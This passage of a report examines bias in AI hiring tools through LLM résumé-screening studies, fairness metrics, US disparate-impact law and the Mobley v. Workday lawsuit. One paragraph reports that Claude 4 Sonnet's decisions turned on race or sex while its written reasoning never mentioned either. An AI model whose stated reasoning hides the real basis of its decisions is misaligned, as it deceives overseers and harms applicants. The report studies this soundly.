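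Chen and Xiao showed how a test can falsely suggest discrimination. They had models choose between two versions of a résumé, one with a passage about the candidate's background and one without it. When the models had to pick a version, one selection rate was only 39% of the other, which seemed to show severe discrimination. Most of this difference came from the models' tendency to choose whichever résumé came first and to favor more complete résumés. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time.

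### Disability

Researchers have studied disability less than race and sex. Keita and colleagues cite a review of field experiments, which found that human employers discriminate against disabled and older candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, studied how LLMs treat answers to the voluntary disability questions on many application forms. Among candidates with the same sex, race, qualifications and experience, the models consistently favoured those who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer. An employer can avoid this particular problem by not passing the answers to the screener.

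A mention of disability in the résumé itself is harder to remove. Wilson and Caliskan describe a 2024 study by Kate Glazko and colleagues in which ChatGPT ranked résumés that mentioned a disability-related award highest in only 25% of cases, although an extra award should have helped. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested cues to disability, age, sex, language and place of residence on an embedding-based ranking system. No cue changed scores or shortlists by more than the limits the researchers had set. But the test covered only five jobs and 100 base candidates, and the company has an interest in the result.

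### Instructions and internal edits

The simplest remedy for unequal treatment by an LLM is to tell it not to discriminate. This worked in early tests, but Karvonen and Marks found that it fails under more realistic conditions. They used four anti-bias instructions. With a simple prompt, the gap between Black and White candidates was close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were usually smaller. They remained when Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

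Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter reading it would have seen no sign of bias.

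These models are no longer current. But Vohra and Ravikiran's null result came from minimal prompts, similar to the simple prompts with which Karvonen and Marks also found almost no gap. It therefore doesn't establish that newer models would stay neutral when a prompt is full of company details.

Gerszberg and colleagues also tried instructions, asking the models to be fair or to give reasons, but neither reliably reduced the differences in how the models treated men and women. Asking for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

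Karvonen and Marks then tried editing the models' internal workings. As an LLM reads a text, it represents each piece of it as a long list of numbers, called an activation. They averaged the activations for texts about White candidates and for texts about Black candidates, and used the difference between the averages as a direction that represents race. They did the same for sex. Whenever the model reads an application, the edit replaces each activation v with

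v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − m)u,

where u is the direction, ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along it, and m is the midpoint between the two groups. If the average is 6 for White candidates and 2 for Black candidates, the midpoint is 4. An activation at 7 moves to 4, as does one at 1, and everything unrelated to that direction stays the same.

Editing the four open models this way reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to under 1. It also worked when a college was the only cue to race, although the directions used for the editing came from a separate set of invented examples. The edited models lost 0.1 to 3.7 points on a general knowledge test, which does not measure how well they judge qualifications.

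The evidence for this method is stronger than the evidence for any instruction, but few employers can use the method directly because it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that rent out models generally don't provide. The edit covered only two races and two sexes, and most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description.

### A name is not race

A common objection to name-swap tests is that names convey more than race. Keita and colleagues note that names also suggest education, income and citizenship. A model that marks down a distinctively Black name may be responding to an assumption about social class, and Wilson and Caliskan's results show that it may be responding to how common the name is.

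Including a name on a résumé can change its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to otherwise identical ones without. One Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. In other cases, any name raised the score.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a name effect as a precise measure of racial bias, but it is a weaker defence of the tool. An applicant whose score falls because of a distinctively Black name is worse off whether the model associates the name with race or with poverty, and neither is relevant to the job. Using many names, as Keita and colleagues did, at least prevents a few unusual ones from deciding the result.

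The objection also applies to results that show little or no bias, because a screener can treat names equally and still penalise the way an applicant writes or speaks. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), changing the type of cue altered models' responses more than changing the demographic group did. Results for dialect differed most from those for other cues. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English.

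A null result may also mean that the effect was too small for the test to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran's estimate for shortlisting is consistent with a disadvantage to Black candidates of up to 0.5 points, or 50 fewer people shortlisted out of 10,000. That is small compared with the gaps in the experiments on human employers. A greater uncertainty is whether the result holds for an employer's own prompt, jobs and applicants, since adding a few lines about the company created gaps of up to 11 points in models that had looked neutral.

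## Unequal outcomes: gaps in selection rates and how they are justified

A tool can apply the same rule to everyone, with no protected characteristic in its data, and still advance one group far more often than another. Under US law, this is disparate impact, and an employer can be liable for it without intending to discriminate. But a gap alone doesn't break the law. An applicant who sues has to show what caused the gap, and the employer can then defend it as a result of choosing people who can do the job.

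### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the tool advances 37.5% of group A and 18.75% of group B, so B's impact ratio is 0.50.

Four federal agencies, including the EEOC, set a benchmark for this ratio in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the four-fifths rule, they generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of disparate impact. The tool would meet the benchmark if it advanced 120 of group B's 400 applicants instead of 75 and group A's rate stayed the same. The rule is only a rough guide to which employers deserve a closer look. Agencies can also act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, or disregard a larger one that is based on very few people.

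The ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but group B's average is half a standard deviation lower.

| Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 |

Every row has the same tool and applicants, and only the cut-off changes. A tool can therefore pass when used as a first screen that rejects few applicants, but fail when an employer uses it to pick the top tenth. The ratio also doesn't show differences in rejection rates. In the first row, the employer passes comfortably but rejects 22% of group B and 10% of group A.

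Gaps in selection rates also multiply across stages. If a résumé screen and a scored interview each have a ratio of 0.85 against the same group, each passes the four-fifths rule, but their combined ratio is 0.72, which falls below it. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that balanced final results are no defence for an earlier test that disproportionately screened out one group.

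### Could the gap be chance?

The ratio does not reflect how many people applied. Suppose an employer advances 5 of 10 applicants from group A and 3 of 10 from group B. The ratio is 0.60, which fails the four-fifths rule. But if the employer had picked 8 of the 20 applicants at random, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would have occurred 65% of the time.

Now suppose 10,000 people apply from each group, and the employer advances 50% of A and 48% of B. The ratio is 0.96, which passes easily. For large samples, the usual test divides the gap by the typical size of a chance gap:

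z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, p is the rate for everyone together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. By convention, a z above about 2 counts as statistically significant. Here z is 2.8, and chance would produce a gap this large only about 0.5% of the time. In the example with 1,000 applicants, z is 6.3, so luck is not a serious explanation.

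A significance test has the opposite weakness to the ratio, because with enough applicants almost any gap is significant. With 50 million people in each group and a selection rate near 50%, a gap of 0.02 percentage points would reach a z of 2. An employer therefore needs the ratio to measure the size of the gap and the test to judge whether it is likely to be real. The test also treats every application as independent, so it overstates the strength of the evidence when the same people apply repeatedly, as they do on a large hiring platform.

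### The three steps of a claim

The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that they violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

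In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, sets out how a claim now proceeds:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
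3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Causation is easiest to prove when software alone decides who advances. If recruiters see the scores and then choose, a gap in selection rates may come from the tool, the recruiters or both. The applicant does not have to identify which of the tool's many predictors caused the gap, because the statute lets a court treat inseparable parts of a process as one practice.

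At the second step, an employer would usually offer evidence of validity. No law sets a minimum correlation with job performance, and a correlation of around 0.20 might be enough for one job but not another. The evidence has to concern the job in question, so an employer that bought an LLM screener and never tested it is in a weak position. A high correlation with a biased label should not count for much, because the same bias may have produced the gap in selection rates.

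### Less discriminatory alternatives

Finding an alternative to a paper test once meant designing another test. With machine learning, a developer can produce hundreds of models from the same records by dropping a few predictors, changing how much each error counts or starting the training from a different random point. Many of these models will be about equally accurate but disagree about individual applicants, which computer scientists call model multiplicity.

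Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that many different models can be equally accurate at the same task (multiplicity), so one with a smaller gap in selection rates almost always exists, but that builders seldom find it unless they look for it. They conclude that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for such a model before using a tool.

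In the example with 1,000 applicants, such a search might find the alternative tool below, which advances 165 people labelled able from group A and 75 from group B. The current tool advances 180 and 60.

| | Current tool | Alternative | Perfect match with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced from group A | 225 | 210 | 300 |
| Advanced from group B | 75 | 90 | 100 |
| Labelled able among those advanced | 240 of 300 | 240 of 300 | 400 of 400 |
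| Correct decisions | 780 | 780 | 1,000 |
| Impact ratio | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The alternative serves the employer just as well and does not halve either group's chances, so there is a good case for calling it less discriminatory, even though it still fails the four-fifths rule. The last column shows why improvement is possible. A tool that matched the labels perfectly would have a ratio of 0.50, and no equally accurate tool could have a higher one, because the labels differ between the groups. Real tools make mistakes, and less discriminatory alternatives exist only because equally accurate tools can make different mistakes.

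Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove a general version of this point in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. Given the size of each group and the share of each that is labelled able, only certain combinations of accuracy and selection gap are possible. They identify three other limits. An alternative that looks better on past applicants may not do better on new ones. Finding the best alternative is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to find it in a reasonable time when the problem is large. And if the definition of a less discriminatory alternative considers only the employer's needs, a model can qualify while leaving applicants worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group. Searching is still worthwhile, since Laufer and colleagues found that search methods that need little computation worked well.

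A builder who chooses among many models should check the chosen one on people who played no part in the choice. Label bias is a bigger problem, because "equally accurate" means equally close to the labels. If past assessors missed half of group B's able people, a tool that finds those people will appear to make more mistakes, and a court that insists on equal accuracy may reject the fairest model available.

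Employers also run a legal risk if they choose a model because of its results by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better on it. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The majority added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Comparing models before any applicant has a score looks more like design, while replacing a tool after seeing who passed looks more like New Haven. (Adjusting scores by race or sex is a separate matter, which Congress banned in 1991.)

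### The Justice Department's opinion

The federal government's case against the doctrine also rests on the fear that it pushes employers towards decisions like New Haven's. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the agency applied them. The office answered on 9 June that they were not.

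The Office of Legal Counsel reasons that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group. An employer that is liable for such gaps will therefore be tempted to balance its results by race, and the government may not pressure employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids it to practise itself. To avoid striking down the statute, the opinion reads it as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It relies on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci* and on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that narrowed the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. The change affects every step of a claim:

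| Step | EEOC's 1978 guidelines | Justice Department's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The employer works out which part of its process produced the gap | The applicant must plead, and later prove, that a specific practice caused it |
| Job-relatedness | The employer needs a validation study | Selection procedures are presumptively job-related, and a rational link to a valid purpose is enough |
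| Alternative | The employer looks for alternatives as part of its validation study | The applicant must prove that the alternative works just as well, counting its cost |

The Justice Department told employers that using aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and similar methods would not violate Title VII merely because results differ between groups. In the same opinion, the department complained that the guidelines require 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study of whether a selection method correlates with job performance, which most employers cannot understand.

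A group of former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on 1 July. The law firm Husch Blackwell summarises their statement in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They point out that no other justice joined Scalia's concurrence, that *Callais* was about drawing electoral districts by race, and that the opinion cites no evidence that employers are pressured into racial balancing. They also call disparate-impact law one of the few legal checks on automated hiring.

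The former officials have the better argument about the text. Congress put the burden of proving job-relatedness on employers in 1991 to reverse a Supreme Court decision that had left it with workers, and a presumption that tests are job-related undoes much of that change. The worry about incentives is harder to dismiss, since New Haven did what the opinion describes. But *Ricci* already limits that conduct, and one city's decision doesn't show how often employers act this way.

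The opinion has two odd consequences for machine-learning tools. A vendor with no evidence of validity would benefit from the same presumption as one with years of careful studies. And the third step might become the easiest for an applicant to meet, because developers can easily produce equally accurate models. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that refusing an alternative with no downside can suggest discriminatory intent, but it also holds that changing a neutral practice to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination. An employer that discovers a less discriminatory model would therefore have some reason to fear legal trouble whether or not it uses the model.

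### What is still law

The EEOC is changing its guidance quickly. On 30 June it rescinded two documents on affirmative action, and it has since revoked its guidance on applicants' criminal records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. It has also proposed rescinding the Uniform Guidelines, and with them the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. It was there in October 2026 and appears to still be under review.

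The EEOC may also lose information. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reports that the administration wants to drop a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of employers to submit annual data on the demographic make-up of their workforces. The data cover employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate an impact ratio, but the agency can use them to decide where to look for one.

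An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel does not amend Title VII or bind the courts, as Husch Blackwell notes, and only Congress or the Supreme Court can end disparate-impact liability. Applicants can still sue employers themselves, as they did in the main AI case. Seyfarth reports that even before the executive order, the EEOC had not started a lawsuit of its own over an employer's use of AI, apparently not counting the iTutorGroup case, which concerned fixed age limits.

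States and cities can also act on their own. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) lists California and New Jersey among the states that have passed or proposed rules on testing hiring tools for discriminatory outcomes, and New York City requires audits with published impact ratios. An employer that stopped measuring its selection rates because federal agencies had lost interest would take a considerable risk. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that until Congress passes new laws, traditional civil-rights law is one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable for these systems.

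### Mobley v. Workday

The largest test of these rules is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and has been rejected every time. He says one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He also says he was rejected for a job whose requirements matched those of the contract work he was already doing for the same company.

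Mobley complained to the EEOC in June 2021. The agency dismissed his charge in November 2022, and he sued Workday on 21 February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency", as Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* recounts, but it let him try again.

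Mobley's second complaint added the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. Workday replied that it only supplies software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Mobley's theory in July 2024, in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Lin reasoned that if employers hand over the job of rejecting applicants, whoever takes it on can be liable, whether a person or a program does the work. She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know, and without agency liability nobody would be. Lin assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage. The EEOC, under its previous leadership, had filed a brief supporting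 him.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people aged 40 and over could choose to join. One of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that this is not a recommendation, that employers use the feature in different ways or not at all, and that the applicants' qualifications vary too much for one case. Lin answered in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that whether the system has a disparate impact by age is a single question common to all the applicants. Workday's first argument is not persuasive, because if a recruiter reads only the strong matches, a lower label has much the same effect as an automatic rejection. The third argument is stronger, but the standard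 at this stage was low.

Workday said in its filings that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). That figure includes rejections by recruiters who never used an AI feature.

In January 2026 Lin cancelled the plaintiffs' deadline for seeking a class action and asked their lawyers to explain "troubling delays" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists the later rulings. On 1 June the court held that attorney–client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age-discrimination law. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that they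 cannot, so a higher court may eventually have to settle the point. The Justice Department's June opinion doesn't help Workday here, because it expressly leaves age claims aside.

On 22 June Lin also allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday calls the allegations false in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. It says its technology assesses only qualifications and its testing confirms the tools do not harm protected groups. Because of the privilege ruling, the plaintiffs cannot check those tests. Without such data, an applicant would also struggle to prove that a less discriminatory model exists.

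The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants as well. By September 2026 they had asked for a class action, as Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported. The proposed classes allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that:

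- two different companies built the three features at issue, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up;
- for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that any AI feature scored them;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections;
- the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

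The expert doesn't address causation, which is a serious problem for the plaintiffs because causation is the first step of their claim. A long run of rejections can't establish it. If only 2% of applications lead to an interview, 13% of people who send 100 of them will get none by luck alone. Workday's comparison of employers also proves little. People joined the case because employers had turned them down, so they would report rejections from both sets of employers whether or not the software had any effect. A better test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at the same employers before and after they switched a feature on. This would require finding out or estimating the applicants' ages.

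Lin has to decide whether one case can resolve the discrimination claims of everyone in the collective. She does not have to decide yet whether the software discriminates. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their claims individually, which few could afford. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

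## Equal accuracy and equal error rates: why they conflict

Selection rates don't measure whether a tool's predictions were correct. Other standards of fairness compare how accurate the tool is for each group, or how often it makes each kind of mistake. A tool usually can't meet all of these standards when a larger share of one group than another is labelled able, even though they all sound reasonable.

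### Four standards

Psychologists had a standard for this long before machine learning. Under a test that Cleary proposed in 1968, a score is fair if it predicts performance equally well for each group, so that one regression line fits everybody. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, give the usual equation:

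performance = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃SG

S is the applicant's score, and G is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else. If b₃ is not zero, an extra point of score predicts a different change in performance for each group. If b₃ is zero but b₂ is not, one group performs better on average than the other at the same score. Psychologists call either case predictive bias.

Suppose people who score 60 on a test have an average job performance of 70 if they are in group A and 66 if they are in group B. A single line fitted to everyone will predict a value in between, which is too low for A and too high for B. Zhang and colleagues report that, in research on employment tests, a single line typically overpredicts the performance of racial minorities. A test can therefore have a much lower selection rate for a minority group and still, by Cleary's standard, be biased in that group's favour.

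Three other standards apply to yes-or-no decisions:

- Equal precision. The people whom the tool advances are equally likely to be able, whichever group they come from. This mainly protects the employer. It also helps successful applicants, whose colleagues might otherwise suspect them of having met a lower standard.
- Equal true-positive rates. The true-positive rate is another name for recall, the share of able applicants whom the tool advances. This standard protects able applicants.
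- Equal false-positive rates. Applicants who are not able have the same chance of advancing in each group. A false positive in hiring is a lucky break, so this standard shares out the luck. It also matters to the rivals who lose a place.

### Deriving the conflict

In the example with 1,000 applicants, precision is 0.8 and the true-positive rate is 0.6 in both groups. But the false-positive rate is 0.15 for group A and 0.05 for group B, and no tool could close that gap without changing precision or the true-positive rate.

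Let n be the number of applicants in a group, p the share of them labelled able, PPV the precision (positive predictive value), and TPR and FPR the true-positive and false-positive rates.

1. The tool advances TPR × p × n able applicants.
2. For each of them, it also advances (1 − PPV)/PPV applicants who are not able. With a precision of 0.8, that is one for every four.
3. The group contains (1 − p) × n applicants who are not able. Dividing the number of false positives by this gives

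FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

For group A, p is 0.5, so the false-positive rate must be 1 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. For group B, p is 0.25, so the rate must be ⅓ × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.05. The rates differ because A has three times as many able people as B, while each group has 300 people labelled not able. With one false positive for every four true positives, A has 45 false positives and B has 15.

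An employer can treat the groups more equally in one respect only by giving up equality in another. The table shows how group B's results change if group A's stay the same.

| | Advanced | Precision | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 225 of 600 | 80% | 60% | 15% |
| Group B, current tool | 75 of 400 | 80% | 60% | 5% |
| Group B, with A's error rates | 105 of 400 | 57% | 60% | 15% |
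| Group B, with A's selection rate | 150 of 400 | at most 67% | at most 100% | at least 17% |

The tool cannot match both A's precision and A's false-positive rate, because it would have to advance 180 able people from a group with only 100.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that equal accuracy and equal error rates conflict for scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that one such score was racially biased because its error rates differed by race. In the paper's 2016 version, Chouldechova showed that these differences follow directly from using a score without predictive bias on groups that reoffend at different rates. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in general at about the same time. A false positive can mean a harsher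 penalty for a defendant, so the group with the higher false positive rate is worse off, whereas in hiring that group is better off because a false positive favours the applicant.

The conflict disappears in two cases. In the first, the same share of each group is able, so p/(1 − p) is the same for both. In the second, the tool never advances anyone who is not able, so the false-positive rate is zero in both groups. The second case is unrealistic, but groups can come close to the first. If p were 0.50 in one group and 0.45 in the other, the false-positive rates would be 0.15 and 0.12, a difference few people would object to.

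When the conflict is large, there is a strong case for prioritizing equal true-positive rates, because able applicants have the best claim to the job. But selective labels make this standard one of the hardest to check.

### If the labels are biased

All four standards depend on the labels being correct. Suppose again that half of each group can do the job, but past assessors labelled only 100 of the 200 able people in group B as able. If the labels were accurate, the standards would not conflict. A tool could meet all four by advancing 150 people from B, 120 of them able, which would give B the same 37.5% selection rate as A.

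However, this tool would look unfair in the employer's records. If it found the recorded and the overlooked people equally well, only 60 of the 150 would have the label "able". Its measured precision would be 40% for group B, compared with 80% for A, and its measured false-positive rate would be 30%, compared with 15%. An analyst who trusted the labels would conclude that the tool gave group B an unearned advantage.

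Cleary's test has the same weakness. If supervisors rate group B's members 5 points too low, a tool that predicts those ratings perfectly will pass, and one that predicts real performance will seem to overpredict for B. Passing the test is therefore good evidence of fairness only if the performance measure is fair. In the SIOP white paper *Algorithmic Justice*, Yankov, Wexler and colleagues (2020) advise employers to find out whether a vendor trained its tool on supervisors' ratings.

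### The diversity–validity dilemma

Psychologists encountered a practical version of this conflict decades ago and call it the diversity–validity dilemma. Some of the tests that best predict job performance also show large score gaps between groups, so an employer that wants both good predictions and a diverse workforce has to compromise.

Mental ability tests are the standard example. *Using Natural Language Processing to Increase Prediction and Reduce Subgroup Differences* (Campion, Campion and colleagues, 2024) puts the average gap between Black and white test-takers at about one standard deviation. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread and half of white applicants pass, only 16% of Black applicants will, an impact ratio of 0.32. For questionnaires about a person's background and experience, the gap is about a third of a standard deviation, which would give a ratio of 0.74.

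The dilemma is probably milder than psychologists used to think. In 2022 Sackett and colleagues re-examined the statistical corrections behind the accepted validity figures, including those for mental ability tests. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta analytic matrix* (2024) uses updated figures and reports that employers still have to give up some validity to reach an impact ratio of 0.80, but less than earlier estimates suggested. Olenick and Somaraju argue in *On the undervaluing of diversity in the validity–diversity tradeoff consideration* that such calculations still underestimate the benefits of diversity.

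An obvious solution is to add a second test with a smaller gap, but this can make things worse. If an employer adds together two scores with equal spread, the gap in the total is

d = (d₁ + d₂) / √(2 + 2r),

where d₁ and d₂ are the gaps on the two tests, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose the first test has a gap of 1 and the second a gap of 0.5, and they are uncorrelated. The combined gap is 1.5/√2 = 1.06, which is larger than on either test alone. The gaps add up in full, while the spread of scores grows by only 41%, because people who do well on one test often do worse on the other. Even a second test with no gap at all would only reduce the total to 0.71.

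### Changing the data

Builders can try to reduce gaps by changing the data, the goal of training or the final scores. The simplest change to the data is to remove predictors that reveal group membership. Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023) explain in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* how such predictors get into a model. If supervisors rate men lower than women, the phrase "my husband" in an interview will predict a higher rating, because the speaker is probably a woman.

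Rottman and colleagues, all of whom worked for HireVue, used recorded interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one US organisation. The organisation hired 13,518 of them without using scores from a tool, and later rated their quality as instructors. Software turned each transcript into 16,285 predictors, most of which recorded whether the applicant had used a particular word. The team ranked the predictors by how much they widened gaps between groups relative to their effect on the predictions, removed the worst 100, retrained the model and repeated the process up to 40 times.

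Removing 4,000 predictors almost eliminated the gap between Black and white applicants, but the correlation with ratings fell from 0.56 to 0.42. A word can indicate both an applicant's group and how well they teach, so removing it loses both kinds of information.

Another approach is to rebalance the training data. In a second study in their article, Zhang and colleagues used data on 2,501 applicants for service jobs, labeled by whether the employer had advanced them to the next stage. They added copies of successful Black and Hispanic applicants, or similar artificial ones, until every group in the training data had the same success rate. They repeated this with many algorithms and sets of predictors, training 9,702 models in all.

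Rebalancing made little difference. For the most accurate type of model, the impact ratio rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for Black applicants and from 0.61 to 0.65 for Hispanic applicants, while accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%. The models had no data on race, so rebalancing could only change the weights on predictors that all applicants shared, and new applicants from different groups still differed on those predictors. The study had no data on job performance, so accuracy measured only how well the models matched the employer's past decisions.

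### Adding information

The third option is to collect or score information that the employer previously ignored. Campion, Campion and colleagues tested this on 1,828 applications to the US Air Force's Officer Training School. A board of three senior officers had scored each application using mental ability tests, numerical data such as college grades, and text such as job histories, achievements and letters of reference. The researchers used software to sort the text into categories and count them.

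The text scores helped predict the boards' decisions and, among people admitted, performance in training. They improved predictions of training performance even when the model already included the boards' own scores. Adding them to the tests and numerical facts also narrowed the racial gaps. The dilemma seems to rule out improving prediction and narrowing gaps at the same time. The text probably does both because it covers experience and interests, which test scores miss and which differ less between groups. In a 2016 study of job applications, text scores had almost no racial gap, and their correlation with test scores ranged from about 0 to 0.3. Giving equal weight to such a score and a test with a gap of 1 would reduce the gap to between 0.62 and 0.71.

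This is the most promising remedy, because it doesn't require giving up accuracy, but the evidence is thin. Only 141 of the applications came from Black candidates. In an average-sized sample, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change in the gap only if the change was at least 0.42 standard deviations. Training performance is also not the same as performance in the job that follows. Campion, a co-author, described the study in 2025 as the only one to have shown both gains at once. The applications date from 2019, before candidates could have an LLM write their statements, so a repeat with current applicants would be especially useful.

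### Changing the goal of training

If the labels differ between groups, a model trained to match them gains accuracy by reproducing the difference. Rottman and colleagues' second method removes some of that incentive by adding a penalty. The model minimises

prediction error + α × (size of the weights) + β × (gaps between groups).

The α term is a standard guard against fitting noise in the data. For the β term, the program squares the difference between each group's average score and the overall average, then adds the squares. If the overall average is 50, group A's is 52 and group B's is 47, the sum is 2² + 3² = 13. A larger β allows more prediction error in order to make the gaps smaller.

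Rottman and colleagues applied the penalty to race, sex and age together. The penalty doesn't need performance ratings, so they could also use data on applicants who were never hired. The last column of the table, which is not from their study, converts each gap to an impact ratio, assuming bell curves with equal spread and a cut-off that half of white applicants pass.

| | Correlation with ratings | Black–white gap (standard deviations) | Impact ratio |
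|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 predictors removed | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| 4,000 predictors removed | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Penalty, β = 100 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

The penalty works better than removing predictors. With β at 0.3, the gap shrank by a third, and the loss of validity was too small to distinguish from chance. With β at 1, the tool would only just meet the four-fifths rule at this cut-off, and would fail it if the employer were much more selective.

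These figures may be better than most employers could expect. The correlation of 0.56 is far above the 0.20 typical of the tools in Campion's review, and it is based on a single rating of perceived quality as the measure of performance. HireVue's software also estimated each applicant's race, sex and age from their name and video images, with a reported accuracy of 87% for race. Rottman and colleagues expect that asking applicants for this information would have given better results.

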